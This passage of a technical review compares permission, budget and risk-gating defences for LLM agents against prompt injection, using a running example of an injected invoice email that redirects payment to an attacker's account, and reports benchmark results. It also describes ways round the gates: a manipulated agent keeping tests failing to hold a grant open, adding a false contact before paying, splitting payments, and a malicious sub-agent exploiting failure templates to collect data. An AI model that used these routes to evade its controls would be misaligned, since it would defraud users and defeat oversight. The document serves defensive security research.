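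| Reachable | What the tools can do in this environment | Payments that the user's bank login allows |
| Admissible | What the policy permits now or could permit after a request | Payments to suppliers in the address book |
| Executable | What the agent can do right now | A payment to this supplier, once the agent has looked it up |

A sandbox limits what is reachable, and a fixed list of permitted actions usually stays the same for the whole task. Santos-Grueiro's monitor, PORTICO, also limits what is executable at each moment. In the paper's example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file, `api.py`, and carry it over into another, `serialization.py`:

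1. Before the task, someone writes a contract. It gives the agent `api.py` and its tests from the start, offers `serialization.py` on request and forbids a file of packaging notes.
2. The agent requests `serialization.py`. The monitor finds the matching rule in the contract and issues handles, which are references that work only for this file and this grant.
3. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
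4. The tests pass, and the monitor cancels the handles.
5. If the agent tries an old handle again, the monitor refuses, even though the file's name is still in the agent's context.

The agent can't extend or end a grant by making claims about its progress. The monitor responds only to events from trusted sources, such as a test the monitor ran, a signal from the workflow software or a person's decision. But the sample contract lets the agent edit one of the test files, so a manipulated agent might be able to keep the tests failing and the grant open until something else closed it. For the invoice agent, closing the grant when the bank confirms payment would be better and would also prevent a second payment.

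A capability system can take back a grant if a program sits between the holder and the resource, passing requests on until the owner tells it to stop. Some computer scientists once thought this was impossible, but Mark Miller (not Tallam's co-author) and Shapiro reply in *Paradigm Regained* that the supposed proofs considered only who holds access to what. PORTICO also puts a program in the middle, a monitor that looks up each handle before it lets a call through.

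Santos-Grueiro's main comparison was between PORTICO and a monitor that issued the same grants but never withdrew them. PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse a grant after it should have ended, and the other monitor allowed all ten. This follows almost directly from the design, since withdrawal was the only difference. The reduction in completed work is more informative. On coding tasks that often needed extra files, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed list of permitted tools. With its initial grants alone, PORTICO completed only 21%. On real software projects, it succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, while the monitor that never withdrew grants succeeded in all 42. Some contracts had closed grants too early.

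PORTICO recorded no forbidden actions in its main tests, but the monitor used the same contract to block actions that the scorer used to count violations, so the result doesn't show that the contracts were right. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long the contracts take to write.

### Limits learned from past tasks

RATION derives its limits from the user's request and from records of similar tasks, so no one has to write a contract by hand. Before the agent starts, a language model extracts any explicit limits from the request, such as a named recipient, a maximum of $200 per transfer or a total of three emails. It also assigns the request to a category of past tasks. The category determines which tools are permitted and sets thresholds for the number of calls, the number of calls that change something or contact someone, and the number of tokens. By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile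 of past runs.

An ordinary program then enforces the policy. It blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses an unlisted tool. If a call would exceed a threshold, the program only holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider, then multiplies the threshold by 1.5. A threshold of four changes, for example, would rise to six and then to nine. The thresholds are therefore a soft gate, since an agent that persists can continue.

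If future tasks resemble past ones, about 5% of ordinary runs will exceed each threshold, and between 5% and 15% will exceed at least one. The interruptions go to the agent, so the user doesn't have to deal with them. RATION also adds few model calls. In one set of telecom tasks, it used 2.17 million tokens, compared with 1.63 million without a defence and 4.29 million with Progent. A request that fits no category gets access to every tool and the highest thresholds of any category.

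Du and colleagues say that RATION tracks accumulated risk, but it counts activity rather than harm. A €4,000 payment counts as one change, the same as moving a calendar event. Counting activity works against an injection that makes the agent do a lot of extra work. But the request "Pay the invoice in my inbox" names no payee, a category for paying bills would permit the payment tool, and B has to allow only one change. RATION would therefore probably let a fraudulent payment through unless the user had named the account or the developer had added a rule about payees.

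### Charging for authority

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes charging an agent for each minute it holds extra authority. The agent's owner sets a baseline, which the agent always holds without charge, and an envelope, the most it may request. The organisation's security staff set a ceiling, which forbids certain combinations regardless of the agent's budget. Between the baseline and the ceiling, the agent takes out leases, which draw on a budget that refills over time. A lease ends when its time runs out, when the agent gives it up or when the budget is empty.

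The price per minute is

$$\rho = s \sum_g h_g\, w_g$$

where the sum covers every extra grant $g$ the agent holds. The weight $w_g$ is the grant's power: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor $h_g$ starts at 1 and rises if the agent has recently made many requests. The multiplier $s$ rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. The main combination consists of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send or change something outside. With one of the three present, $s$ is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses any request that would add the third. These properties stay with the session even after the agent gives up access, because what it has read is still in its context.

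Suppose a coding agent has read public bug reports, which are untrusted, and has to fix a public project. The charge for reading the code is $1.5 \times 1 = 1.5$ units a minute. Reading and writing it brings in the second property, so the rate rises to $3 \times (1 + 3) = 12$ units a minute. If the agent reads for six minutes, then requests write access for another six and gives up both permissions, the total charge is 93 units, including a small surcharge for the repeated request. Holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would bring the total to 240. The agent can see these charges, so it can choose the plan that needs less authority.

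In a second example, a bug report contains instructions to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent requests access to one private project a minute, and each request takes more of its budget until the budget can't cover the ninth. The ceiling then blocks the agent's attempt to publish the code. The budget alone wouldn't have prevented the leak, because the agent had already had access to eight private projects for 11 to 18 minutes each.

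Parkinson and colleagues show that the budget limits how much extra authority the agent can hold, whatever it does. Multiply the weight of each extra grant by the minutes the agent holds it, and call the sum $E$. Over a period of $T$ minutes,

$$E \le B + rT + \Delta$$

where $B$ is the budget at the start, $r$ is the refill rate and $\Delta$ is any extra credit the owner approves. With their example budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute, the limit for an hour is 900, enough to hold one write grant for the whole hour five times over. A bank transfer takes a second. They acknowledge this problem and recommend that irreversible powers be forbidden by the ceiling or need approval for each use.

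The ceiling can also favour the wrong action. When the invoice agent makes a payment, it already has two of the three properties, because it has read an untrusted email and the payment changes something outside. If the owner labels the address book as sensitive, looking up the supplier (A) adds the third, and the ceiling blocks the correct payment. An agent that skips the lookup and pays the attacker stays below the ceiling, so the owner would also have to exclude unknown payees from the envelope. Nobody has tested the proposal with a real agent, so it is unknown whether a language model would respond to the prices.

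### Who has to approve

A language model can also decide how much authority a task needs. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) proposes a judge that reads the agent's stated goal, writes a set of permissions, and reports a risk score and its own uncertainty. If both are low, the agent gets a short-lived token without human involvement. In one example, changing a firewall scores 9.5 out of 10, above a threshold of 8, so a security analyst has to approve it. But the agent writes the goal that the judge reads, and a manipulated agent could describe a dangerous task as routine. Fleming and colleagues leave this attack to future work and report no experiments.

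These designs ask for human decisions at different points:

| Design | Who sets the limits | What ends a grant | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The developer, in a policy for each tool | No expiry; it checks each call | When writing the policies |
| PORTICO | Whoever writes the contract | A trusted event, such as a passed test | When writing the contract, and during the task if it requires approval |
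| RATION | A model, from the request and past runs | The end of the task | Not during the task, by default |
| Elastic least privilege | The owner and the security staff | The lease, the agent or an empty budget | When the budget can't cover a request |
| Fleming and colleagues' judge | A model, with thresholds set by the organisation | The token's expiry | When risk or uncertainty is high |

Asking a person about every action quickly stops working because people get used to clicking "approve". Parkinson and colleagues quote one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been legitimate, so the high rate doesn't prove that the users were careless, but it suggests that a rare malicious request would arrive among many harmless ones.

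A better rule for when to ask can reduce the number of prompts. If an agent pays 200 invoices a month and six of them give a new account, asking only about new accounts cuts the prompts from 200 to six. Tallam and Miller would let the agent read open data freely, ask for quick confirmation of some changes within the user's own environment, and require multi-factor approval for anything irreversible or visible outside, so their scheme would still ask about all 200 payments. They say similar schemes preserve over 90% of legitimate work, but the source they cite is a general guide to access control.

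The system can also combine requests. In the example of the stolen code, the owner gets a single request for 22 private projects while the agent is supposed to be summarizing bug reports, which looks far more suspicious than 22 separate prompts for one project each. Parkinson and colleagues add that the explanation should come from facts the system has recorded, because an attacker may control the agent's account of what it is doing. For the invoice, "Pay €4,000 to ACCT-7781?" gives the user little information for judging the payment. A more useful prompt would include the facts that the account number came from an email and that the address book lists a different account for this supplier, along with advice to phone the supplier on a number already on file.

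## How do risk-aware search and permissions work together?

A permission can stop the invoice agent from paying an unknown account, but the agent still has to choose among the calls that remain. A risk term helps with that choice, though it can't rule out any call. A planner can use both by applying the permissions to every call the model proposes, ranking the permitted calls by a risk-adjusted score, and checking the top-ranked call again before it runs. Literature searches found no published agent that combines a risk term in UCT with capability permissions, although several systems come close.

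### A combined procedure

This pseudocode is an illustration, not a published algorithm:

```
refused = empty list
repeat up to 3 times:
    start a tree at the real present state
    until the search budget runs out:
        SELECT    walk down the tree, taking the action with the highest
                  Q + c*sqrt(ln N / n) - lambda*R
        EXPAND    for each call the model proposes at the leaf:
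                      drop it if it breaks its schema
                      drop it if the policy forbids it in the predicted state
                      drop it if it matches an entry in refused
                      otherwise estimate its risk R and add it to the tree
        SIMULATE  predict what follows, without running any real tool
        BACK UP   update Q and n along the path
    if the root has no permitted call: stop and ask the user
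    choose the root call with the highest Q - lambda*R
    EXECUTE   check the call again, with its real arguments and the real state
              if the policy allows it: run it, record it, and finish
              otherwise: add the call and the reason code to refused
stop and ask the user
```

Checking permissions at expansion keeps the planner from wasting visits on forbidden actions. In the earlier search, 50 of the 100 visits went to paying the account in the email (B). If the policy applied only to the final choice, those visits would go to a call that could never run. With B out of the tree, the planner can use them to explore looking up the payee (A), forwarding the invoice (C) and whatever follows from them.

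This check has to use the state the planner predicts at that point in the tree. At the root, the agent has no capability to pay anyone. Below A, the planner can assume that the lookup has returned a capability to pay the supplier, so it can add that payment with a placeholder for the account number.

The check at execution protects the user. By then the call contains the actual account number and amount, and the real state may differ from the predicted one. A colleague may have paid the invoice, or the grant may have expired. This check must run in a program that neither the model nor the planner can bypass. A mistake in the expansion check can then waste time or hide a useful branch, but it can't cause an unauthorized payment.

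### Where each gate fails

In the earlier example with $\lambda = 1$, an email that lowers B's estimated risk from 0.40 to 0.05 defeats the soft gate, because B then scores 0.80 against A's 0.65. Raising $\lambda$ would hardly help. B leads by 0.18 before the penalty, and its estimated risk is now only 0.03 higher than A's, so $\lambda$ would have to exceed 6 for A to score higher. A rule that allows payments only to accounts in the address book blocks B whatever its score.

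In the opposite case, the permission misses an error that the risk term catches. Suppose the supplier sends a genuine invoice for €40.00, but the agent misses the decimal point and drafts a payment of €4,000. The policy allows the call because the payee is in the address book and the amount is below the €5,000 limit. An estimator that takes into account that the supplier has never charged more than €100 might put the risk at 0.50. If paying now has a plain UCT score of 0.80, the penalty lowers it to 0.30. Rereading the invoice has a plain score of 0.60 and a risk of 0.01, so it scores 0.59 and the agent does that instead.

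The developer could add a rule that compares the amount with a purchase order, but many bills have no purchase order, and their amounts vary from month to month. An unusual amount can raise the risk score without blocking the payment.

| Case | Payee rule | Risk term |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's account, accurate risk estimate | Blocks it | Ranks it last |
| Attacker's account, estimate lowered by the email | Blocks it | Ranks it first |
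| Supplier's account, amount 100 times too high | Allows it | Ranks it low |
| Supplier's account, inflated amount, estimate lowered by the email | Allows it | May rank it first |

The last case requires a dishonest supplier who is already in the address book and who adds a sentence to the email explaining the higher price. The risk term and the permission check can then fail together, unless the developer keeps the email's text away from the risk estimator.

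### Hiding tools until the agent has authorisation

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose Risk-Aware Causal Gating, which penalises risk when it chooses a plan and also hides tools the agent isn't yet authorised to use. Each tool has a contract that lists the facts it needs, the facts it produces, its risk level and any authorisation it requires. The tool `transfer_funds`, for example, requires the fact `payment_confirmed`, which another tool, `confirm_payment`, can establish. Before each action, a program takes these steps:

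1. It searches for the sequence of tools $\pi$ that reaches the goal with the lowest score, where each step costs $c_i = 1$ and the risk value is 0 for low, 1 for medium and 4 for high:

$$\mathrm{score}(\pi) = \sum_{i \in \pi} c_i + \lambda \sum_{i \in \pi} \mathrm{risk}_i$$

2. It takes the tools that could run next on that path.
3. It hides those with medium or high risk whose authorisation is missing.
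4. If no tools remain, it shows the lowest-risk tool that can establish the missing authorisation. If no trusted tool can, it asks the user to intervene.

The language model can call only the tools it is shown. Low-risk tools read or search. Medium-risk tools make changes the user can reverse, such as moving a file, and high-risk tools send, delete, share or pay.

Iyer and Babu chose the risk values so that the planner would never prefer one irreversible action to a short chain of reversible ones. Whether the values achieve this depends on $\lambda$ and the length of the chain. A chain of $k$ harmless steps scores $k$ and a single high-risk step scores $1 + 4\lambda$, so the planner prefers the chain only if $k < 1 + 4\lambda$. If the steps are reversible changes with medium risk, each scores $1 + \lambda$, and the planner prefers the chain only if $k(1+\lambda) < 1 + 4\lambda$.

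| $\lambda$ | Longest harmless chain that wins | Longest medium-risk chain that wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 1 step |
| 1 | 4 steps | 2 steps |
| 2 (the default) | 8 steps | 2 steps |
| 4 | 16 steps | 3 steps |

The default $\lambda$ is enough for harmless steps in their benchmark, where no path has more than six steps. For medium-risk steps, no value of $\lambda$ is enough. Four of them score $4 + 4\lambda$, which is always 3 more than the irreversible action, so the planner would delete a file rather than make four reversible changes. Increasing the gap between the values for medium and high risk would fix this.

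Preparation also doesn't improve a path's score. Every way of paying the invoice ends with `transfer_funds`, so every path has the same penalty, and a lookup only adds a step. In this case, the agent acts carefully because the gate hides `transfer_funds` until the agent has confirmation.

The gate in turn depends on the score. Iyer and Babu ran a scripted agent on 182 tasks, and the gate showed it no unauthorised tool at any $\lambda$. The agent completed every task when $\lambda$ was 1 or more, but only 89% at $\lambda = 0.5$, where the planner chose dangerous shortcuts and got stuck because the gate hid the tools they required. It failed about 20 tasks, which is the number built around such a shortcut. A low $\lambda$ therefore reduced how much work the agent completed but did not make it less safe.

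The authorisation applies to a tool but not to its arguments, so once `payment_confirmed` is true, the agent can call `transfer_funds` with any account number. Iyer and Babu list wrong arguments among the errors their method doesn't prevent. The combined procedure therefore needs its check at execution. Some of the authorisations are also weak. In the benchmark, reading an email establishes `deletion_approved`, although this doesn't show that the user wants to delete it.

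### Rejecting a step that exceeds the budget

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, apply a cost budget to a whole task but search only one step at a time. For each action that the agent proposes, their system, TAS, does the following:

1. It samples 200 versions of the action's output and gives each a price for its risk.
2. It computes a weighted average of the most expensive 5%.
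3. It compares this average with what is left of the budget. If the average is lower, the agent goes ahead. If the two are equal, the agent takes this step and then stops.
4. If the average is higher, TAS rejects the action, returns to the state before it, masks the action and samples another one.
5. If, for example, three retries fail, it gives a fixed safe response and ends the task.

The weights grow exponentially towards the worst outcome, but over the last 5% they differ by a factor of only $e^{0.05}$, or about 1.05. The measure is therefore almost the same as CVaR with $\alpha = 0.95$.

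The price combines a formula with a language model's judgement. The formula is

$$c = b\,\phi_{\text{op}}\,\phi_{\text{ext}}\,\phi_{\text{pii}} + \phi_{\text{name}}$$

The base $b$ is 0.5, 2, 6 or 12, depending mainly on keywords in the tool's name and arguments. The factor $\phi_{\text{op}}$ ranges from 0.8 for reading to 2.2 for irreversible actions. The next two factors raise the total for outside email or web addresses and for personal data. The last term adds at most 2 for words such as "transfer" in the tool's name.

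With the keywords in the paper, the formula gives these prices for the invoice agent, before any adjustment by the language model:

| Call | Calculation | Price |
|---|---|---|
| `read_email` | 6 × 0.8 | 4.8 |
| `lookup_payee` | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.4 |
| `send_money` | 6 × 2.2 | 13.2 |

Pan and colleagues use a budget of 20. After reading the email, the agent has 15.2 left, which is enough for B. The formula deducts the same amount for paying the supplier, because it doesn't check whose bank account the money goes to. The shared budget does help prevent duplicate payments. Reading, looking up and paying together use 18.4 of it, so TAS would refuse a second payment of the same invoice, which rules that check only the current call would allow.

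The same budget can also block correct work. If the agent reads two emails before the lookup, it has 10.0 left, which isn't enough to let it pay the supplier. Reading emails uses this much of the budget because the word "email" counts as a danger sign. If the developer renamed `send_money` to `transfer_payment`, two keywords would match, the base would double, and the call would need more than the whole budget from the start. TAS doesn't look ahead, so it can't save part of the budget for a payment it will need to make later. A tree search could compare how much of the budget each route would use in total before taking the first step.

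It is hard to tell how often TAS refuses harmless actions. Pan and colleagues report that it wrongly flags 36.7% of benign cases with GPT-4o, but they also report 43.3% for an agent with no defence, which flags nothing. Both figures equal 100% minus the share of tasks completed, so they appear to measure unfinished tasks. Sampling and scoring raised the agent's total computation to 2.34 times that of an undefended agent.

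### Gates on stored action sequences

A planner can also search a tree that already exists. In *Traversal-as-Policy*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) build a "gated behaviour tree" from records of past runs. A program cuts the records into short sequences of tool calls that each serve one purpose, such as completing and submitting a form. It then merges the successful sequences into a tree. On a new task, the language model describes its next step in words, a program finds the branch with the closest description, and the model carries out only that branch's sequence.

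Gates check every high-risk call before it runs, including deletions, network messages and reads of sensitive files. The gates come from past violations:

1. A program replays an unsafe run and finds the shortest part that still breaks a safety rule.
2. A language model writes a small program that rejects calls like those.
3. The new gate has to reject the recorded violations. It may reject at most 1% of recorded safe calls, or 2% if it applies to only one branch.
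4. Later updates can add restrictions but can't readmit a recorded unsafe call that an earlier gate rejected.

If the agent stalls or the gates keep blocking it, the program looks for the cheapest path to a stored success on a similar task. Moving to a sequence $u$ costs

$$1 + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{risk\_level}(u)$$

and the gates still check every high-risk call along the path. This recovery step comes closest to the combined procedure, because a soft gate ranks the routes and a hard gate checks the calls. It uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way of finding shortest paths, so it has no simulations and no exploration bonus. The risk level depends on what kinds of resources a sequence touches, so a payment to the attacker and a payment to the supplier would get the same level.

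The agent can also leave the tree. If no branch matches the model's description well enough, the agent works without the tree for a few steps, and only the gates restrict it. An invoice agent could leave the tree to skip the lookup, and a gate would then have to recognise B.

Most of the gates check only structured facts, such as file paths and web domains, so an attacker can't get past them with persuasive wording. Others send an excerpt of an outgoing message to Llama Guard, a language model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. Li and colleagues call these gates deterministic because the same input always produces the same answer, but an attacker who influences the message could still find wording that the classifier accepts every time.

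Li and colleagues tested the tree with GPT-4o on 500 software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and on the 812 web tasks in WebArena:

| Agent | Repairs completed | Repairs with a violation | Web tasks completed | Web tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 34.6% | 2.8% | 19.7% | 3.4% |
| General gates only | 38.8% | 0.8% | 19.3% | 0.9% |
| Gates and the final tree | 73.6% | 0.2% | 66.9% | 0.2% |

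The gates removed most of the violations but did little to help the agent complete tasks. Its performance improved only when it could follow a tested route from the tree, and the size of that improvement calls for caution. The method completed 73.6% of tasks using a tree with no SWE-bench records, but 63.1% in a test that held out only individual tasks, which should have been easier. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o answered 97.9% of the questions the tree covered, and a store of tool sequences seems unlikely to supply that much scientific knowledge.

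### What the planner should learn from a refusal

When the check at execution refuses a call, the combined procedure masks that call, because otherwise the planner may choose it again. A low reward isn't enough to prevent this, since UCT's exploration bonus eventually brings the planner back to every action in the tree. The mask should last as long as the reason for the refusal. For example, a payment refused because the agent hadn't looked up the payee should become available after the lookup. In a gated behaviour tree, a recorded violation stays blocked permanently.

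The reason for a refusal also determines how many actions the planner should mask. If the policy returns only a refusal, the planner may try €3,999 to the same account, and then €3,998. If the policy returns the code "payee not in address book", the planner can drop every payment to that account and look up the supplier. The code must not include text from the refused call, because text such as the payment reference could carry an attacker's words into the planner's context.

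*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) presents a channel of this kind for teams of agents. A trusted planner divides a task among several agents, any of which may be malicious. If an agent can't finish its part, the planner receives only entries from a fixed list of 13 failure templates, such as "capability not granted", "input artifact absent" and "information not found", rather than an explanation in the agent's own words. Each template comes with suggested repairs.

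The planner can repair the unfinished part of the plan in seven ways: run a subtask again, rewrite its instruction, change its permissions, give it to another agent, add a subtask, remove one, or change which earlier results a subtask receives. A program then checks the repaired plan against the permissions. If a repair needs a permission that the task's policy doesn't include, the user decides. If the user says no, the program rejects the repair and blocks it while the planner is handling that failure, so the planner can't repeat the request until the user gives in. A repair budget limits how many failures the planner may respond to.

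An agent can choose from 12 of the templates, since only the system reports a missing reply. The agent can report several at once, which allows $2^{12} - 1 = 4{,}095$ different reports, but none can contain an account number or a web address.

The fixed list can make the planner less effective. Mallick and colleagues tested Kaer on 14 tasks that require a change of plan, with no attackers present, and compared it with a version that passed on free-text explanations:

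| Model | Completed with templates | Completed with free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.3% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.7% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.4% | 51.4% |

Kaer mostly failed when the planner needed a specific fact that an agent had found, such as where a missing figure was published. In the invoice example, an agent that found a letter about the supplier's new bank account could report that its instructions were wrong, but not where the letter was. The planner also receives no sign of the error if an agent reports success with a wrong result. Mallick and colleagues added a language model that checks each result and can only accept it or select templates. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this raised completed runs from 29 to 38 out of 70.

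A malicious agent that knows the list can still influence the repairs. If it reports that an input is missing, the first suggested repair gives it the results of another subtask. It can repeat the report to collect more results until the repair budget runs out. Every repair stays within the permissions, so the user never has to approve one. Mallick and colleagues say that Kaer limits this attack but doesn't prevent it.

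### Harm from combined actions

Checking actions one at a time can allow every step of a harmful plan. Suppose the developer lets the invoice agent add contacts to the address book, which is useful when the user meets a new customer. The agent can then add ACCT-7781 under the supplier's name and pay it. The policy allows both calls because the account is in the address book by the time the agent pays it.

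The risk term can also fail to rule out this plan. Suppose the estimated risk is 0.03 for adding a contact and 0.02 for paying a listed payee. If the two-step route has the same plain UCT score as B, 0.85, then with $\lambda = 1$ its first step scores 0.85 − 0.03 = 0.82, which is still higher than A's 0.65. Tree search makes such routes easier to find because it tries many sequences and returns to those that complete the task.

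The harm of a sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ can be written as

$$H(a_1,\dots,a_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} h(a_t) + I(a_1,\dots,a_T)$$

where $h(a_t)$ is the harm of each action alone and $I$ is the extra harm from combining them. For the two-step payment, the separate risks add up to 0.05. The real risk is the same as B's, 0.40, so $I$ is 0.35. A limit on each call restricts the individual terms, and a shared budget restricts their sum, but neither restricts $I$.

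A shared budget does work when harm accumulates. If the policy blocks a payment of €6,000 because the limit is €5,000, the planner may learn to make two payments of €3,000. Each is within the limit, but each uses 13.2 of the shared budget, so TAS would block the second. A rule that limits the day's total payments would also block it.

When a combination of actions causes the harm, the check needs a record of earlier actions. Li and colleagues give the example of a gate that blocks a network message if the agent has just read a sensitive file and packed it into an archive. Their gates record only the last four high-risk calls in the current sequence, so three unrelated file changes between packing and sending would push the read out of the record. A label that stays attached to the data, as in CaMeL, isn't lost this way.

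Iyer and Babu assign risk levels to one tool at a time, and they acknowledge that this misses harm from combinations of tools. Their authorisation rule would still help with the false contact, because only a trusted source may establish an authorisation. An address-book entry that the agent copied from an email wouldn't count.

A tree-search planner can readily apply such rules because each node records the whole path that led to it. The expansion check can therefore forbid a payment to any contact the agent has added since it read the email. Looking ahead also helps the agent avoid dead ends. Suppose an agent has to publish a price list and summarise a confidential contract, and a rule forbids publishing anything after reading confidential data. If it reads the contract first, it can't publish the price list. A planner that applies the rule along each branch will find that it has to publish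 first.

The path in the search tree covers only the current task. If the agent adds the false contact on Monday while sorting the inbox and pays the invoice on Friday, Friday's tree starts with the attacker's account already in the address book. To block that payment, the address book would have to record who added each entry and where the account number came from.

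## Does gating hold when inputs are adversarial?

An attack test starts with an ordinary task, such as paying the invoice in the inbox. The tester chooses a goal for the attacker, such as a payment to ACCT-7781, and hides text promoting that goal in something the agent will read. The agent then works in a simulated mailbox and bank. Afterwards, a program checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

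Testers usually report the attack success rate, completion under attack, and completion without attack. Completion under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent finishes the user's task. It is measured on the same runs as the attack success rate, but the two don't add up to 100%, because an agent can pay the supplier and also forward the mailbox to the attacker, or do neither. Completion without attack is measured on separate runs with nothing injected.

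A low attack success rate means little without the other two measures. Du and colleagues tested a simple filter that removes tools before the agent starts. On one benchmark it cut attack success from 53.7% to zero, but the agent then completed none of its tasks. A weak model can look safe for a similar reason. When Pan and colleagues ran Qwen2-72B without any defence, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only about 9% of the tasks.

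### The benchmarks

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) is the most widely used test. Its agents do office work, send Slack messages, manage bank accounts and book travel, and the attacks arrive in the results of their tool calls. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten agent scenarios and five attack templates. The newer AgentDyn requires agents to revise their plans. DTap, from 2026, covers 14 fields of work and uses an automated attacker, rather than templates, to write its attacks.

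Du and colleagues used one standard attack template each for AgentDojo, AgentDyn and ASB, and every template was built around an injected instruction. A good result on these tests is therefore little evidence that the agent would refuse to pay an invoice that gives a false account number but contains no instruction.

Small scoring decisions also affect the results. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because anyone who controls the hotel listings could mislead a human in the same way. They corrected the scores for a third attack by hand, because AgentDojo's program counted it as successful if the malicious call appeared in the record, even when Progent had blocked the call.

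### Results on shared benchmarks

The table shows attack success and task completion before and after each defence was added. Each system's developers ran its tests, except for CaMeL, which Du and colleagues tested. TAS is Pan and colleagues' tail-risk budget, and its ASB rows cover indirect injection.

| Defence | Model | Benchmark | Attack success | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
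| Progent | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent | GPT-4o | ASB | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same |
| TAS | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 47.5% → 3.9% | 56.7% → 63.3% |
| TAS | GPT-5.2 | AgentDojo | 6.8% → 1.4% | 76.9% → 76.4% |
| TAS | GPT-4o | ASB | 62.0% → 45.7% | 80.0% → 79.5% |
| TAS | GPT-5.2 | ASB | 63.2% → 42.3% | 92.0% → 94.8% |
| RATION | GPT-5.4 | DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
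| RATION | GPT-4.1 | AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| RATION | GPT-4.1 | AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| RATION | GPT-4.1 | ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |
| CaMeL | GPT-5.4 | DTap | 38.7% → 28.4% | 80.7% → 68.7% |
| CaMeL | GPT-4.1 | AgentDyn | 53.7% → 0.2% | 68.3% → 0.0% |
| CaMeL | GPT-4.1 | AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.2% | 86.0% → 42.5% |
| CaMeL | GPT-4.1 | ASB | 46.8% → 19.0% | 77.8% → 44.8% |

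Rows from different papers can't be ranked against each other because the undefended agents and sample sizes differ. Without a defense, attack success on AgentDojo ranges from 6.8% to 62.5%, depending on the model and set-up. Du and colleagues' percentages and margins of error are consistent with about 400 attacked runs on ASB but only 60 tasks without attack on AgentDyn. With 60 tasks, RATION's loss of five percentage points on AgentDyn would be three tasks.

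Three papers report AgentDojo results for Progent, and they disagree widely:

| Tested by | Model | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent's authors | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| RATION's authors | GPT-4.1 | 62.5% | 7.1% |
| TAS's authors | GPT-4o | 47.5% | 46.5% |

The excluded hotel attacks are too few to explain the gap between 1.0% and 46.5%. In these tests a language model writes most of Progent's rules, so the result depends on that model's prompt, the rules that apply to every task and the software version. In Pan and colleagues' test, Progent stopped almost no attacks, which suggests that its rules permitted nearly every call. Developers should therefore test the exact configuration they will deploy rather than rely on a published figure.

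CaMeL's two weak results are surprising because it keeps untrusted text away from the planner. Its protection depends on the policy for each tool, and someone had to supply policies for all 14 of DTap's fields. The 28.4% may therefore reflect those policies as much as CaMeL's design.

TAS reduced attack success on ASB but left it above 40% with both GPT models. Pan and colleagues report average safety improvements of 47.95% against direct injection and 70.25% against indirect injection across four models, but the averages in their table give relative reductions of about 41% and 39%.

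Security also requires more computation. Progent and TAS each more than doubled it, while RATION added about a third. With the simple tool filter, the agent used less than half as many tokens as it did undefended, mostly because the filter left it unable to do much.

### Which of RATION's limits stopped the attacks

RATION combines hard limits with soft ones, and Du and colleagues measured attack success as they switched them on one after another:

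| Limits in force | DTap telecom tasks | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Limits on single calls, taken from the user's request | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Plus limits on totals, taken from the request | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Plus a list of permitted tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Plus thresholds on activity | 6.4% | 1.4% |

The hard limits accounted for most of the reduction in attack success. The activity thresholds, which only prompt the agent to reconsider, did not change attack success on the telecom tasks. On AgentDyn, they reduced it by another 4.5 percentage points, while task completion without an attack fell from 70.0% to 63.3%.

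These results depend on requests that state limits, and a request like "Pay the invoice in my inbox" states none. The test conditions also favoured RATION because it learned its tool lists and thresholds from an undefended agent's runs on other tasks in the same benchmark, so those tasks closely resembled the ones it was tested on.

### Tests the authors wrote themselves

Two of the systems have mainly been tested on cases their authors designed or adapted. Iyer and Babu wrote 80 tasks in which a dangerous tool looks useful before the agent is authorised to use it, and attacked each with three wordings of an injected instruction. Zhang and colleagues tested evidence-carrying agents, which need a certificate for every condition of an action. They attacked the agents' verifiers, then tested the whole system, and also replayed recorded tasks from six outside benchmarks.

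| System and test | Cases | Attacks or unsafe actions that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating, scripted agent | 240 | 25% without the gate, 0% with it |
| The same, with seven language models | 240 per model | 25% without the gate, 0% with it |
| The same gate, with forged authorisation (scripted agent) | 240 | 25% |
| Evidence-carrying agents, attacks on the verifiers | 1,700 after repairs | 15% before the repairs, 0% after |
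| Evidence-carrying agents, complete tasks | 200 | 0% |
| Evidence-carrying agents, browser tasks | 120 | 0% |
| Evidence-carrying agents, replay with certificates assumed correct | 7,488 | 0% |

Iyer and Babu used a scripted agent instead of a language model. The script obeys an injected instruction whenever the tool that instruction requires is visible, so the results show what happens if a model never resists. All the attacks succeeded when every tool was visible. For comparison, 25% succeeded with an earlier filter that shows only the next useful tool, whatever its risk. That figure reflects how the tasks were built, because 20 of the 80 contain a dangerous shortcut and the filter reveals the tool the attack needs only in those 20.

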